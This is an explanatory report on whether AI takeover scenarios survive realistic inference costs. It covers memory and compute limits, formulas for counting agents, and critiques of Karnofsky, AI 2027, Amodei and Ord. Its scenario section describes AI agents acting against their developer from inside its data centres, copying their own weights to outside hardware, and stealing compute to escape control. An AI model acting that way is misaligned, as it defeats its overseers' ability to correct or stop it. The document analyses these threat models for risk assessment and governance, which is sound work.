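# Do AI takeover scenarios survive realistic inference costs and compute budgets?

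## What takeover scenarios assume about running AI agents

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain power that humans cannot take back. Takeover is one form of loss of control, a wider outcome in which people suddenly or gradually lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems. Many takeover scenarios rest on the assumption that once one sufficiently capable system exists, someone (or the system itself) can run a very large number of copies at little cost.

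*Counting AGIs*, an essay posted on LessWrong in November 2024, describes two extremes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do on its own virtually anything a human professional can do. The world would change little at first if each AGI needed so much computing power that only a few could run, but it would change suddenly and everywhere if each needed so little that hundreds of millions could run. Where real systems fall between these extremes depends on chips, memory and money.

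### From one trained model to many copies

The AI systems in these scenarios are mostly large language models. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until it performs well. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of words that average roughly three quarters of an English word.

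An agent is a model that works on a task, sometimes for hours, by planning, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and choosing its next step based on the results. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines one agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

A model's weights are data, so anyone who holds them can load them onto more than one set of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this property "train once, deploy many". Training a human expert, by contrast, produces only one expert. A developer commonly trains a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), but running one instance takes only a few dozen.

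A copy here means one running session of a model. A few dozen chips hold one loaded set of weights, which can serve hundreds of sessions at the same time, so a thousand copies may share one set of stored weights. Starting the first copy on new hardware therefore takes a lot of equipment, but adding a second takes very little more.

### What a running agent uses up

Arithmetic is the simplest part of running a model to count. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the standard rule that each token takes about two FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models is only part of the total. Attention, the step that looks back over earlier text, adds more operations as the text grows longer.

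Memory is less obvious but often matters more. Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, which serves as the session's working context. During decode, the model produces its output one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the weights and the KV cache from memory again. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, while decode mostly leaves them waiting for data.

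Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the processor. Decoding for a single session, with weights stored at the usual 16 bits, needs only about one operation per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while it waits for data.

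Operators get around this by batching. They fetch each weight once and apply it to many sessions together, so extra copies cost little once one is running. Batching doesn't help with working context, because each session has its own, apart from any opening text that sessions share. Long contexts also limit the size of the batch. By Singh's figures for Llama-3-70B, an older open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, the weights occupy 140 gigabytes and one session with 128,000 tokens of context occupies another 42. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves 500 gigabytes after the weights are loaded. That is enough for eleven such sessions, but keeping the arithmetic units fully busy would take a batch of nearly 300. Newer designs compress the cache (Singh puts DeepSeek-V2's at about a fifth of the size per token), but it still grows in proportion to the length of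 the session.

Agents run long sessions in which they read source files and tool results far longer than anything a person would type. *Lachesis* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the context of agent workloads peaks at 29 times the length typical of chatbots. An agent may also start sub-agents, each with its own context. The operator could discard the cached context between steps and rebuild it, but that means repeating the computation. In the agent sessions behind *DualPath* (2026), more than 95% of the context typically carried over from one round to the next, so it is usually better to store it. When Yang and colleagues simulated a server of eight recent Nvidia chips at 128,000 tokens of context, its memory was full while each decoding step took only 21% to 25% of the time they allowed for it, so memory rather than speed limited how many agents the server could run.

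Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, serving one large open model, could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second if each request carried 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, output would fall to about 500 million tokens per second. This fortyfold drop probably overstates how much long inputs would slow agents, because the calculation has the chips reprocess the whole input at every request, which a stored cache avoids.

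These limits can change. In the same simulation, replacing half the memory stacks with a proposed kind of fast flash storage roughly quadrupled output. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of FLOP alone is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a stock of chips can serve.

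Agents also use electricity and chip time. Analysts often measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that a stock of 15 million needs more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 700 watts each. For chip time, the operator pays to own or rent the hardware for as long as the agent occupies it, including while the agent waits for a tool to finish and its context stays in memory.

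### Two formulas

*Counting AGIs* estimated a population by dividing the available computing power by the amount one AGI needs. With two corrections, that becomes the first formula:

Number of agents = total computing power × share given to inference × utilisation ÷ computing power per agent

Developers can use only a share of their chips to run agents because they also need chips for training and experiments. *Counting AGIs*, drawing on Epoch AI's research, assumed that an even split between training and inference was roughly the best use of a developer's chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful work. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs and got utilisation of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for moving data.

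Computing power per agent is the hardest term to pin down, because the operator partly chooses it. The operator chooses how fast each agent runs, and the faster it runs, the fewer agents the hardware can sustain. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays real coding sessions and finds how many agents a system can sustain at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second each. The operator also chooses how much to rely on inference scaling, which means getting better results by using more computing power each time the model runs, for instance by letting it reason longer or by sampling several answers and keeping the best. If a model needs heavy inference scaling to match a human expert, far fewer copies may be able to run at that level than the model's size would suggest.

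The second formula concerns money:

Cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate + cost of checking

An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts, on average, for each success. The success rate depends heavily on the length of the task. A common measure of this is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For tasks of that length, the cost per finished task is twice the cost of an attempt, plus the cost of checking. Longer tasks cost more per success because the model fails more often.

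The formula works only if someone can tell a success from a failure, and if a failed attempt loses nothing beyond the money spent on it. Takeover scenarios can break both conditions. For example, an agent caught trying to break into a computer may lose its access altogether and be unable to try again at any price.

The following example applies the formulas to invented numbers. A company owns 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses half of them for inference. At 20% utilisation, that half delivers 10^18 useful FLOP per second. The model uses 250 billion weights for each token, so each token requires 5 × 10^11 FLOP, and an agent producing 20 tokens per second needs 10^13 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^18 by 10^13 gives 100,000 agents running at once.

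Memory also limits how many agents the company can run. Each chip has 100 gigabytes, and the company loads one full set of weights, which takes 1,000 gigabytes, onto each group of 20 chips. That leaves 1,000 gigabytes per group for working context. At 10 gigabytes per agent, each group serves 100 agents, and the 250 groups serve 25,000 in total. This is a quarter of the estimate based on arithmetic capacity alone, so the true utilisation is 5% rather than the 20% the company guessed.

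If a chip costs $2 an hour, the 5,000 inference chips cost $10,000 an hour, or 40 cents an hour per agent. An attempt that takes an agent five hours then costs $2. If half of attempts succeed and checking the successful one costs $4, a finished task costs $8. If only 10% succeed, it costs $24, or $60 if a person has to check every attempt, including failures, at $4 each.

### Agents, hours and workers

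Estimates of how many AI workers the world could run differ by large factors, and part of the spread comes from counting different things.

Concurrent copies are the sessions running at one moment, and working hours are the total time those sessions run over a week. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times a full-time employee's 40. Li and Bye therefore convert 1.9 billion concurrent agents, on a cheap and efficient model, into the working hours of 8 billion full-time people. They add that agents can work much faster than humans, though the quality of the work varies.

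A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one full-time person on tasks the AI can do, a measure that also tries to account for speed and quality. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a back-of-the-envelope estimate from 2025, counted human-equivalents only on tasks that AI systems could already perform, so its total does not describe a general-purpose workforce. Some older estimates converted speed directly into workers. *Counting AGIs* retraces a calculation by the researcher Tom Davidson that counted ten tokens per second as one human, which turned 3 million tokens per second into 300,000 workers. A benchmark of five tokens per second would have produced 600,000.

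In the invented example, the company runs 25,000 concurrent copies. Over a week, they run for as many hours as 105,000 full-time employees work. If an hour of agent time produces as much usable work as a person does in six minutes, the copies amount to 10,500 worker-equivalents. All three numbers describe the same chips. Sub-agents make the count more ambiguous, since a lead agent with five helpers can be counted as one worker or as six sessions.

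### Four kinds of scenario

Takeover and loss-of-control scenarios fall roughly into four kinds. The cost questions for each are how many agents run, for how long, and who pays for them.

In the first kind of scenario, agents act against their developer from inside its own data centres, using access they already have. The developer pays for the computing without knowing what it is used for. Because the agents need no money of their own, the scenario depends on how many of them must take part and how long they can continue before someone notices and shuts them off.

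In other scenarios, agents spread outside those data centres and run from copied weights on hardware that the developer does not control. They must earn money to rent chips, steal computing time or find a human backer, and they must maintain that access for as long as the plan takes. They also need enough memory in one place to load the weights before even one copy can run.

A third kind of scenario involves a feedback loop of automated AI research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* summarises the usual version, in which a company builds a system as good as its top researchers, runs millions of instances of it, and uses their discoveries to train a better generation, which repeats the process. The company willingly pays to run the agents and may do so for months or years. Because the research consists largely of training runs and experiments,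 which also need chips, the company can't use all its chips to run agents, and this limits their number.

Finally, people may lose control gradually through the economy, as companies and governments hand over more and more work and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This would require a great many agents over many years. Customers and taxpayers would pay for the agents through ordinary spending, as long as the agents' work cost less than human work.

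## The case that copies will be plentiful from the start

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough if they rivalled humanity in number. Earlier accounts of takeover, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, mostly imagined a system far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky argued that human-level systems could become that numerous quickly. He estimated that whoever builds the first one could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

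### Karnofsky's calculation

The estimate rests on a footnote, with inputs based on the Bio Anchors report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That report uses comparisons with the human brain to guess how much computing power such a system would need. Karnofsky chose values that fit a fairly early arrival, around 2036:

- Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP. This is about ten times the report's central estimate of what will be available in 2036. It is also near the 30th percentile of the report's estimates of what training would need if the system can learn from tasks with quick feedback.
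- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, about a tenth of the report's central estimate.

Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than a thousand to one and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run on less computing power.

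The total depends heavily on the inputs. With the report's central figure for the compute needed to run a copy and the same training run, it falls to about 32 million. But Karnofsky notes that using central values throughout would raise the total, because the training run would also be much larger.

The 300 million figure measures total work, equivalent to that many copies running for a year. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer trained the system in 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once. If training took three years, they could run about 100 million. All of these figures are based on arithmetic alone and don't account for memory.

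The computation used to train a language model is enough to run many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, training today's models takes about six FLOP per weight for each token processed, while generating a token afterwards takes about two. The computation used in training could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model processed in training, whatever its size. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that is 90 trillion tokens, enough to run about 285,000 copies for a year at ten tokens per second each.

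Karnofsky's figure is about a thousand times higher. To match it at ten tokens per second, a developer would have to train on about 33 quadrillion tokens. His inputs come from a framework based on brains, so they needn't follow this rule. But under the rule, systems that resemble current models would have a much smaller initial population.

The rule also implies that the number of copies grows with the amount of training data. Tom Davidson, who estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, assumed that each new generation would have ten times the weights and ten times the data. Training would then take a hundred times more compute and generating each token ten times more, so the developer could run ten times as many copies. On that assumption, he expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

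### A million copies in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research. AI systems take over in one of the scenario's two endings. By spring 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

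*Compute Forecast*, a supplement by co-author Dean (2025), gives the calculation behind such numbers. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

Dean starts from the world's stock of AI chips, which he expected to reach 100 million H100-equivalents by then, and assumes the leading company has 15% to 20% of it. The company uses 35% of its share for research experiments, 22% for generating training data and 20% for training runs. Running the AI researchers takes 6%, about a million H100-equivalents. Dean keeps this share small because the company would already have plenty of AI researchers, and running more would take chips away from the experiments they need.

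He then assumes that the company designs its own inference chip, with help from its AI systems. Each chip has 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can fetch data), a balance that suits the decode phase. Ten thousand of these chips would run the whole workforce. Dean estimates that they would cost $600,000 each, or $6 billion in total. He projects that the company will spend $100 billion on computing that year.

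The number of copies depends on how many sessions fit in each chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. For early 2027, Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at four bits each. He reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, leaving 11 for working context. A session with 20,000 tokens of context needs 25 gigabytes, so one chip holds 440 sessions and a thousand chips hold 440,000. For each new token, a chip must read all 16 terabytes of weights and context. It reads 720 terabytes per second, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second.

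The company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. If it spreads the model across groups of ten chips and gives each group only ten sessions, the same thousand chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Dean assumes the company chooses a point between these extremes and runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, when it has the equivalent of 4,000 of the new chips.

Much of the later growth comes from making the model smaller. In Dean's forecast, it shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027, even as its ability rises from that of an ordinary researcher to far beyond any human. This relies on the scenario's own feedback loop, in which AI researchers eventually speed up AI progress 2,000-fold and learn to fit the abilities of large models into small ones. The forecast is weak evidence about the first human-level system because the copies that need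 the least compute appear only after a large number of AI researchers have been working for months.

Two of Dean's figures also need adjusting. He reports a million copies producing 500 words per second each in his summary, but 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second in his table for the same quarter, which is less than half as much output. He also assumes 20,000 tokens of context, which he calls typical of use through OpenAI's programming interface at the time but which is short for an agent. At the 128,000 tokens that Yang and colleagues simulated, each of his early-2027 chips would hold about 69 sessions rather than 440, although better compression of the context would recover some of the lost capacity.

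Since then, the forecast's estimate of the chip supply has held up better than its timing. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, but the group's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Dean's method still works well in this situation because it starts from all the chips a company has. Methods that infer the number of copies from the size of one training run will undercount if companies keep buying chips but don't use them for larger runs.

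### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. He also specified that the resources used to train it can run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

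Amodei explains the speed in a footnote. Models at the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, and he notes that the slowdown from larger models had so far roughly offset the speedup from faster chips. His only explanation for the number of copies is that it matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027.

Dean's inputs allow a rough check of Amodei's "millions". Dean expected his 10-trillion-weight model to take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP to train. The same amount of computation would produce 10^15 tokens, enough to run about 3 million copies for a year at ten tokens per second each. Amodei's figure is reasonable for a model of that size and training budget, though at 100 tokens per second the same computation would run only about 300,000 copies.

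In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and applied it to takeover. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027 and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He wrote that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The essay uses the millions of instances as part of its definition of powerful AI and the 50 million as part of a thought experiment, though Fortune (2026) reported the millions as a prediction for about 2027. Amodei gives no calculation that gets from the millions of instances to the 50 million.

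### The range in Counting AGIs

*Counting AGIs* tests how much the estimated number of copies changes with the compute each copy needs. It takes a projected training run, assumes that it lasted 100 days, and calculates the computing power the developer must have. For a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about the largest that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, that is 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per second. The essay then estimates the compute per copy in several ways and converts the copies' output into an equivalent number of human professionals, using benchmarks such as human reading speed, about five tokens per second. One method starts instead from the number of chips a leading company might have.

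| How the essay estimates the number of copies | Human equivalents in 2030 | If the AI needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost rises in step with training cost, at GPT-4's ratio | 130,000 | 130 |
| Running cost stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| A copy needs as much computation as a human brain (10^15 FLOP per second) | 22 million | 22,000 |
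| A company has 102 million H100-equivalents and runs a model 100 times GPT-4's size | 50 million | 50,000 |

The last column adjusts for what the essay calls capabilities per token, because models may match people only through heavy inference scaling or after correcting many mistakes. The essay considers penalties from 10-fold to 100,000-fold and concludes that the initial population will probably be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals, with most methods giving estimates towards the upper end.

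That conclusion depends on the middle column. With a thousandfold penalty, three of the four estimates fall to 50,000 or fewer, and the lowest is about the size of a small company's workforce. The essay gives no evidence about which penalty is realistic. But it shows that the size of the penalty matters more than the chip supply, since the penalties it considers differ by a factor of 10,000, while switching every training chip to inference would only double the number of copies.

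### What the authors state and what they leave out

The four accounts rely to different degrees on the same assumptions: that the training chips will be free to run copies, that running a copy will stay cheap compared with training, that the copies will work reliably, and that someone will let them run. The complaint that threat models leave the assumption of cheap copies unstated is mostly unfair about running costs, which these accounts discuss openly, but fairer about reliability.

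Amodei explicitly says that the training resources can be "repurposed" to run copies. *Counting AGIs* makes the same claim, but assumes that the developer has an equal number of additional chips for further training. Karnofsky's essay assumes that the chips are available without saying so, and he addressed this only when readers asked. Dean doesn't need to assume that the training chips become available, because he gives the copies a small separate budget while training and experiments continue.

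Karnofsky says that training an AI costs far more than running it, and compares this to Microsoft Windows, which was expensive to develop but is cheap to run. Dean calculates the running cost from the model's size and the chip's memory. Amodei includes cheap running in his definition but doesn't give a cost. *Counting AGIs* discusses the assumption at length, drawing partly on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that more efficient algorithms were offsetting the growth in model size. His evidence was that GPT-4 by then cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. But even at a steady price per token, the cost of human-level work depends on how many tokens it takes, and the philosopher Toby Ord has challenged the cheap-copies view on this point.

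Reliability gets the least attention. Karnofsky and Amodei define their systems as competent, so they count every hour of running as an hour of competent work. Dean does much the same by assigning each quarter of 2027 a level of ability. *Counting AGIs* includes a token penalty for clumsy reasoning. None of the four subtracts failed attempts or the work of finding them. If Karnofsky's 300 million copies needed four attempts for each success, they would do the work of 75 million, before subtracting the work of checking the results.

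Karnofsky expects people to create and run huge numbers of AI systems because doing so is profitable, and to place them throughout the economy. He argues that a world in which people hold back might be more dangerous, because one escaped system would find a great deal of unused hardware. In Dean's forecast, the company chooses to run the copies and uses another 4% of its computing power for monitoring, with cheaper models checking about half of what the others read and write. Amodei and *Counting AGIs* assume, without saying so, that someone would let the copies run. This is a serious gap for takeover scenarios, because a company can watch and switch off the copies it runs for profit.

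### Can the developer afford to run them?

Several readers of Karnofsky's essay objected that a developer that can afford to train the system can't necessarily afford as much computing power again to run it. If it spent 99% of its budget on training, the remainder would buy only about a hundredth as much. One reader pointed out that this depends on whether the developer owns or rents its chips. An owner can use them to run the system as soon as training ends, while a renter has to keep paying.

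How much the objection matters depends on the inputs. A hundredth of Karnofsky's total is still 3 million copies running for a year. With Dean's early-2027 model at ten tokens per second, a hundredth is about 32,000 copies, which is a large research workforce but far too few to rival humanity.

Karnofsky accepted that the first such system might use up all its developer's resources. But he argued that if investors had funded a speculative project, at least as much money again would probably be available once it worked. Computing would also keep getting cheaper, so someone would soon have twice the computing power that the training had used.

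*Counting AGIs* counts only the developer's own chips, on the grounds that rivals and governments would keep theirs. One reader replied that a company whose AI can do any remote job could also rent chips, because it can turn them directly into revenue and so outbid all of a cloud provider's other customers. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run AGIs whichever won.

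This is a strong argument about chips that already exist, but developers can't add new ones nearly as fast. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that data centres take a year or two to build and reserve. He said a company that orders enough computing power for $1 trillion in yearly revenue and then earns $800 billion would go bankrupt, so even a developer that expects a country of geniuses buys less than it might want. He also said the industry could not supply $10 trillion of computing power by mid-2027 at any price.

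Amodei also told Patel that a company first decides how many chips to buy, and that demand then determines how many serve customers and how many are left for research. If a new model proved far more valuable than expected, its developer could switch its research chips to running copies and rent more from others. It would have to wait a year or two for any chips not already installed.

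## The case that the first human-level systems will be scarce and expensive

In February 2025 Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He argued that developers were starting to pay for a model's ability every time someone used the model, whereas the case for plentiful copies assumes they pay once, during training. If that continued, the first human-level systems could be few in number and cost more than the people they might replace.

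Ord was responding to two developments in late 2024. OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computing power per question. Soon after, unnamed employees at leading companies told reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 had improved only modestly, perhaps because good training text was running out. Future gains might therefore have to come from inference instead of pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text.

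In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared pre-training to a worker's education and inference to the time the worker spends on each job. An employer who wants a better report can hire someone with more schooling or give the same person 1,000 minutes instead of 10. The schooling happens once, but the extra time adds to the cost of every report.

### Comparing the two routes

Ord offered a rule of thumb for trading one against the other, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

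Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The left side expresses a model's improvement as if it had all come from pre-training. The 0.7 is within the range that earlier studies found, where ten times as much inference often helped as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.

Suppose that the chips that trained a model can run a million copies of it at $1 an hour each, and the developer wants a better model. Using 100 times as much inference on every task gains 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude of effective training compute. To gain as much from pre-training, the developer would need about 25 (10^1.4) times as much training compute. The weights and the data would each grow about fivefold, since Davidson's projection for GPT-5 and GPT-6 has them growing by the same factor, so each token would cost about five times as much.

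| | Original model | Improved by training | Improved by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Compute per task | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Copies on the same chips, at the original pace of work | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per copy per hour | $1 | $5 | $100 |

Ord says that scaling inference by a factor of 100 cuts the number of copies by the same factor, so the developer can put the new model to work on only 1% as many tasks as the original model. He gives the same 1% for a comparison with an equally capable pre-trained model, but the cost figures in his appendix give 5%, because that model is larger and more expensive to run than the original.

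The table holds the number of chips fixed, which understates the difference on the first day. A developer that completed the larger training run in the same time would need 25 times as many chips, and could then use them to run 5 million copies. But a developer that skipped the larger run could spend the savings on chips for inference, so the gap depends on what each developer buys.

Ord revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an October 2025 technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. He keeps the hundredfold cut in copies, but notes that the developer could equally run the full million sessions, each taking 100 times as long. Amodei expected copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them no faster than people.

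Ord also replaces the formula with the range of 3 to 10, and adds that gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. Across that range, the inference-scaled model in the example costs 10 to 32 times as much to run as its pre-trained equal. The levelling off matters more, and it weakens the case for scarcity. If inference can't bring a model to human level, better training will have to, and copies will be cheaper. However, developers keep raising the point at which gains level off. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

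### The first day and the months after it

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, found this reassuring about the risk of takeover. He suggested that when a superhuman system with a motive to rebel first exists, the world might not have enough computing power to run the number of copies a rebellion would need, and that the system would probably realise this. Ord agreed, but said that running such a system would not stay so expensive forever.

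Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much computing power as the last, so two more steps would take 10,000 times as much. In his example, developers get all the improvement of those two steps from inference, so a system on course to cost $1 an hour costs $10,000 an hour instead. Companies would immediately hand work over to a $1 system, and its developer could spend the profits on renting chips for more copies. That feedback loop could not start at $10,000, because the system would lose money on almost any job.

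The example is extreme by Ord's own figures. Under his formula, replacing two GPT steps would require about 500,000 times as much inference per task, and gains often level off well before that, after a few orders of magnitude. Replacing one step would take about 720 times as much. After allowing for the higher cost of running a larger pre-trained model, the price would be about $72 an hour instead of $1. That is in the range of a skilled professional's pay, so it would slow adoption but not prevent it.

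While human-level AI costs more than human labour, researchers could study it and governments could see it demonstrated before it had changed much. Ord thought that even at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the $6 million. Wiblin added that safety researchers could pay to examine the motives of models that would be in wide use three or four years later. He also pointed out that the further ahead they looked, the more the designs they examined might differ from those of the cheaper systems that came later.

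Ord noted that a company could still secretly run a system beyond human ability internally during this period, because existing rules mostly cover released models. He was most concerned about a developer, or its government, using perhaps a million times the usual amount of inference on work it considered especially important. High prices limit the number of copies, but they also lead developers to use those few copies for the most valuable work, such as AI research or strategic advice. An AI system with bad intentions could do more harm there than in an ordinary office job.

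### What stolen weights would be worth

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training but not the cost of inference, so stolen weights are less valuable when more of the model's ability comes from inference. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and a thief wants to run 1,000 copies for 1,000 hours. At $1 an hour per copy, running them costs $1 million, or 1% of the training cost. At $100 an hour, it costs $100 million, as much as the training did. The same costs would apply to a model that copied its own weights to outside hardware.

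In the Forethought essay, Ord concluded that heavy inference would make model weights less worth securing. In the GovAI report, he says only that it would "somewhat" reduce their value, and he makes an exception for thieves who need few answers. Someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon can afford to spend 100 times as much on a handful of questions. Extra inference also makes up for weaker training, so more models would be good enough for this purpose. Ord estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

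He makes the same exception for models whose weights are already public. In the interview, he said someone with a great deal of computing power might make such a model far more capable, though anyone with that much could probably have trained their own.

Detection also becomes harder, because a developer or a thief can spread inference over many sites, while a large training run works best with all its chips in one place. Ord therefore expects data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips to be less effective. An operator running stolen weights would pay more for each copy but could hide the copies more easily.

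### How distillation could cancel the delay

All this assumes that developers use the extra inference after training. They could also use it during training, and Ord gives that possibility as much weight. For example, a model that reasons at length can write proofs and programs, and the developer can check them and add the best to the next model's training data.

A more powerful version alternates two steps: running a model with far more inference so that it performs better (amplification), and training a model to produce the amplified model's answers without the extra inference (distillation). DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without imitating human games.

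AlphaGo Zero began as an untrained neural network that took a position as input and output a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. DeepMind amplified it with a search procedure that explored possible continuations, running the network thousands of times. Two amplified copies then played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games, which made its outputs more accurate. The improved network made the search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle. Ord calculates that there were about 1,160 rounds.

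After 36 hours, the system had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to zero. After 40 days it reached an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network still rated 3,055, about professional level. Distillation had made professional-level play possible with little compute, but play far beyond any human's still required a compute-heavy search at every move.

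The method would have a model such as GPT-4o reason at great length, then train a new model to give the final answers straight away. In the worked example, one fully successful round with no increase in the model's size would raise the number of copies from 10,000 back to a million. The developer would pay for the hundredfold inference only while generating the training examples. Researchers could study the system while it was still expensive only for as long as the distillation took, and each round could be much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. If the developer did this internally, outsiders would first see the system when it was already cheap.

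Ord doubts that the full method will work for language models. In the interview he put the chance below 50%, perhaps 10%, though he saw a substantial possibility that something similar would work. The process might stall early or need a larger model at each round. It also needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad. Developers can check who won a game of Go or test whether a program runs correctly, but they can't send a regulator 10,000 emails to find out which ones persuade. In the GovAI report, Ord also based his doubt on the fact that no AI company had yet visibly succeeded with the method on language models.

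In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI expects high running costs to be temporary because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. It points out that once a leading model can produce good reasoning, developers can train smaller models to imitate it, a process called distillation. They can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

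### Which route developers have taken

The first reasoning models fit Ord's account well. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separately measures how much they gained from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and from reasoning for longer. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points with the amount of reasoning held fixed. Reasoning chains up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Inference therefore supplied 82% of the improvement, at up to 30 times the cost per use.

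His formula would equate 30 times the inference with about 11 times the training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a similar figure, ten times the training compute for a model without reasoning to match reasoning models on MATH and two other tests.

Using more tokens per task doesn't always make AI more expensive relative to people. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model may use ten times as many tokens because it is doing a job that would take a person ten times as long, in which case its cost as a share of the human cost stays the same. It suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though it illustrates the point with invented data. Ord examined the question in a separate study of what agents cost per hour.

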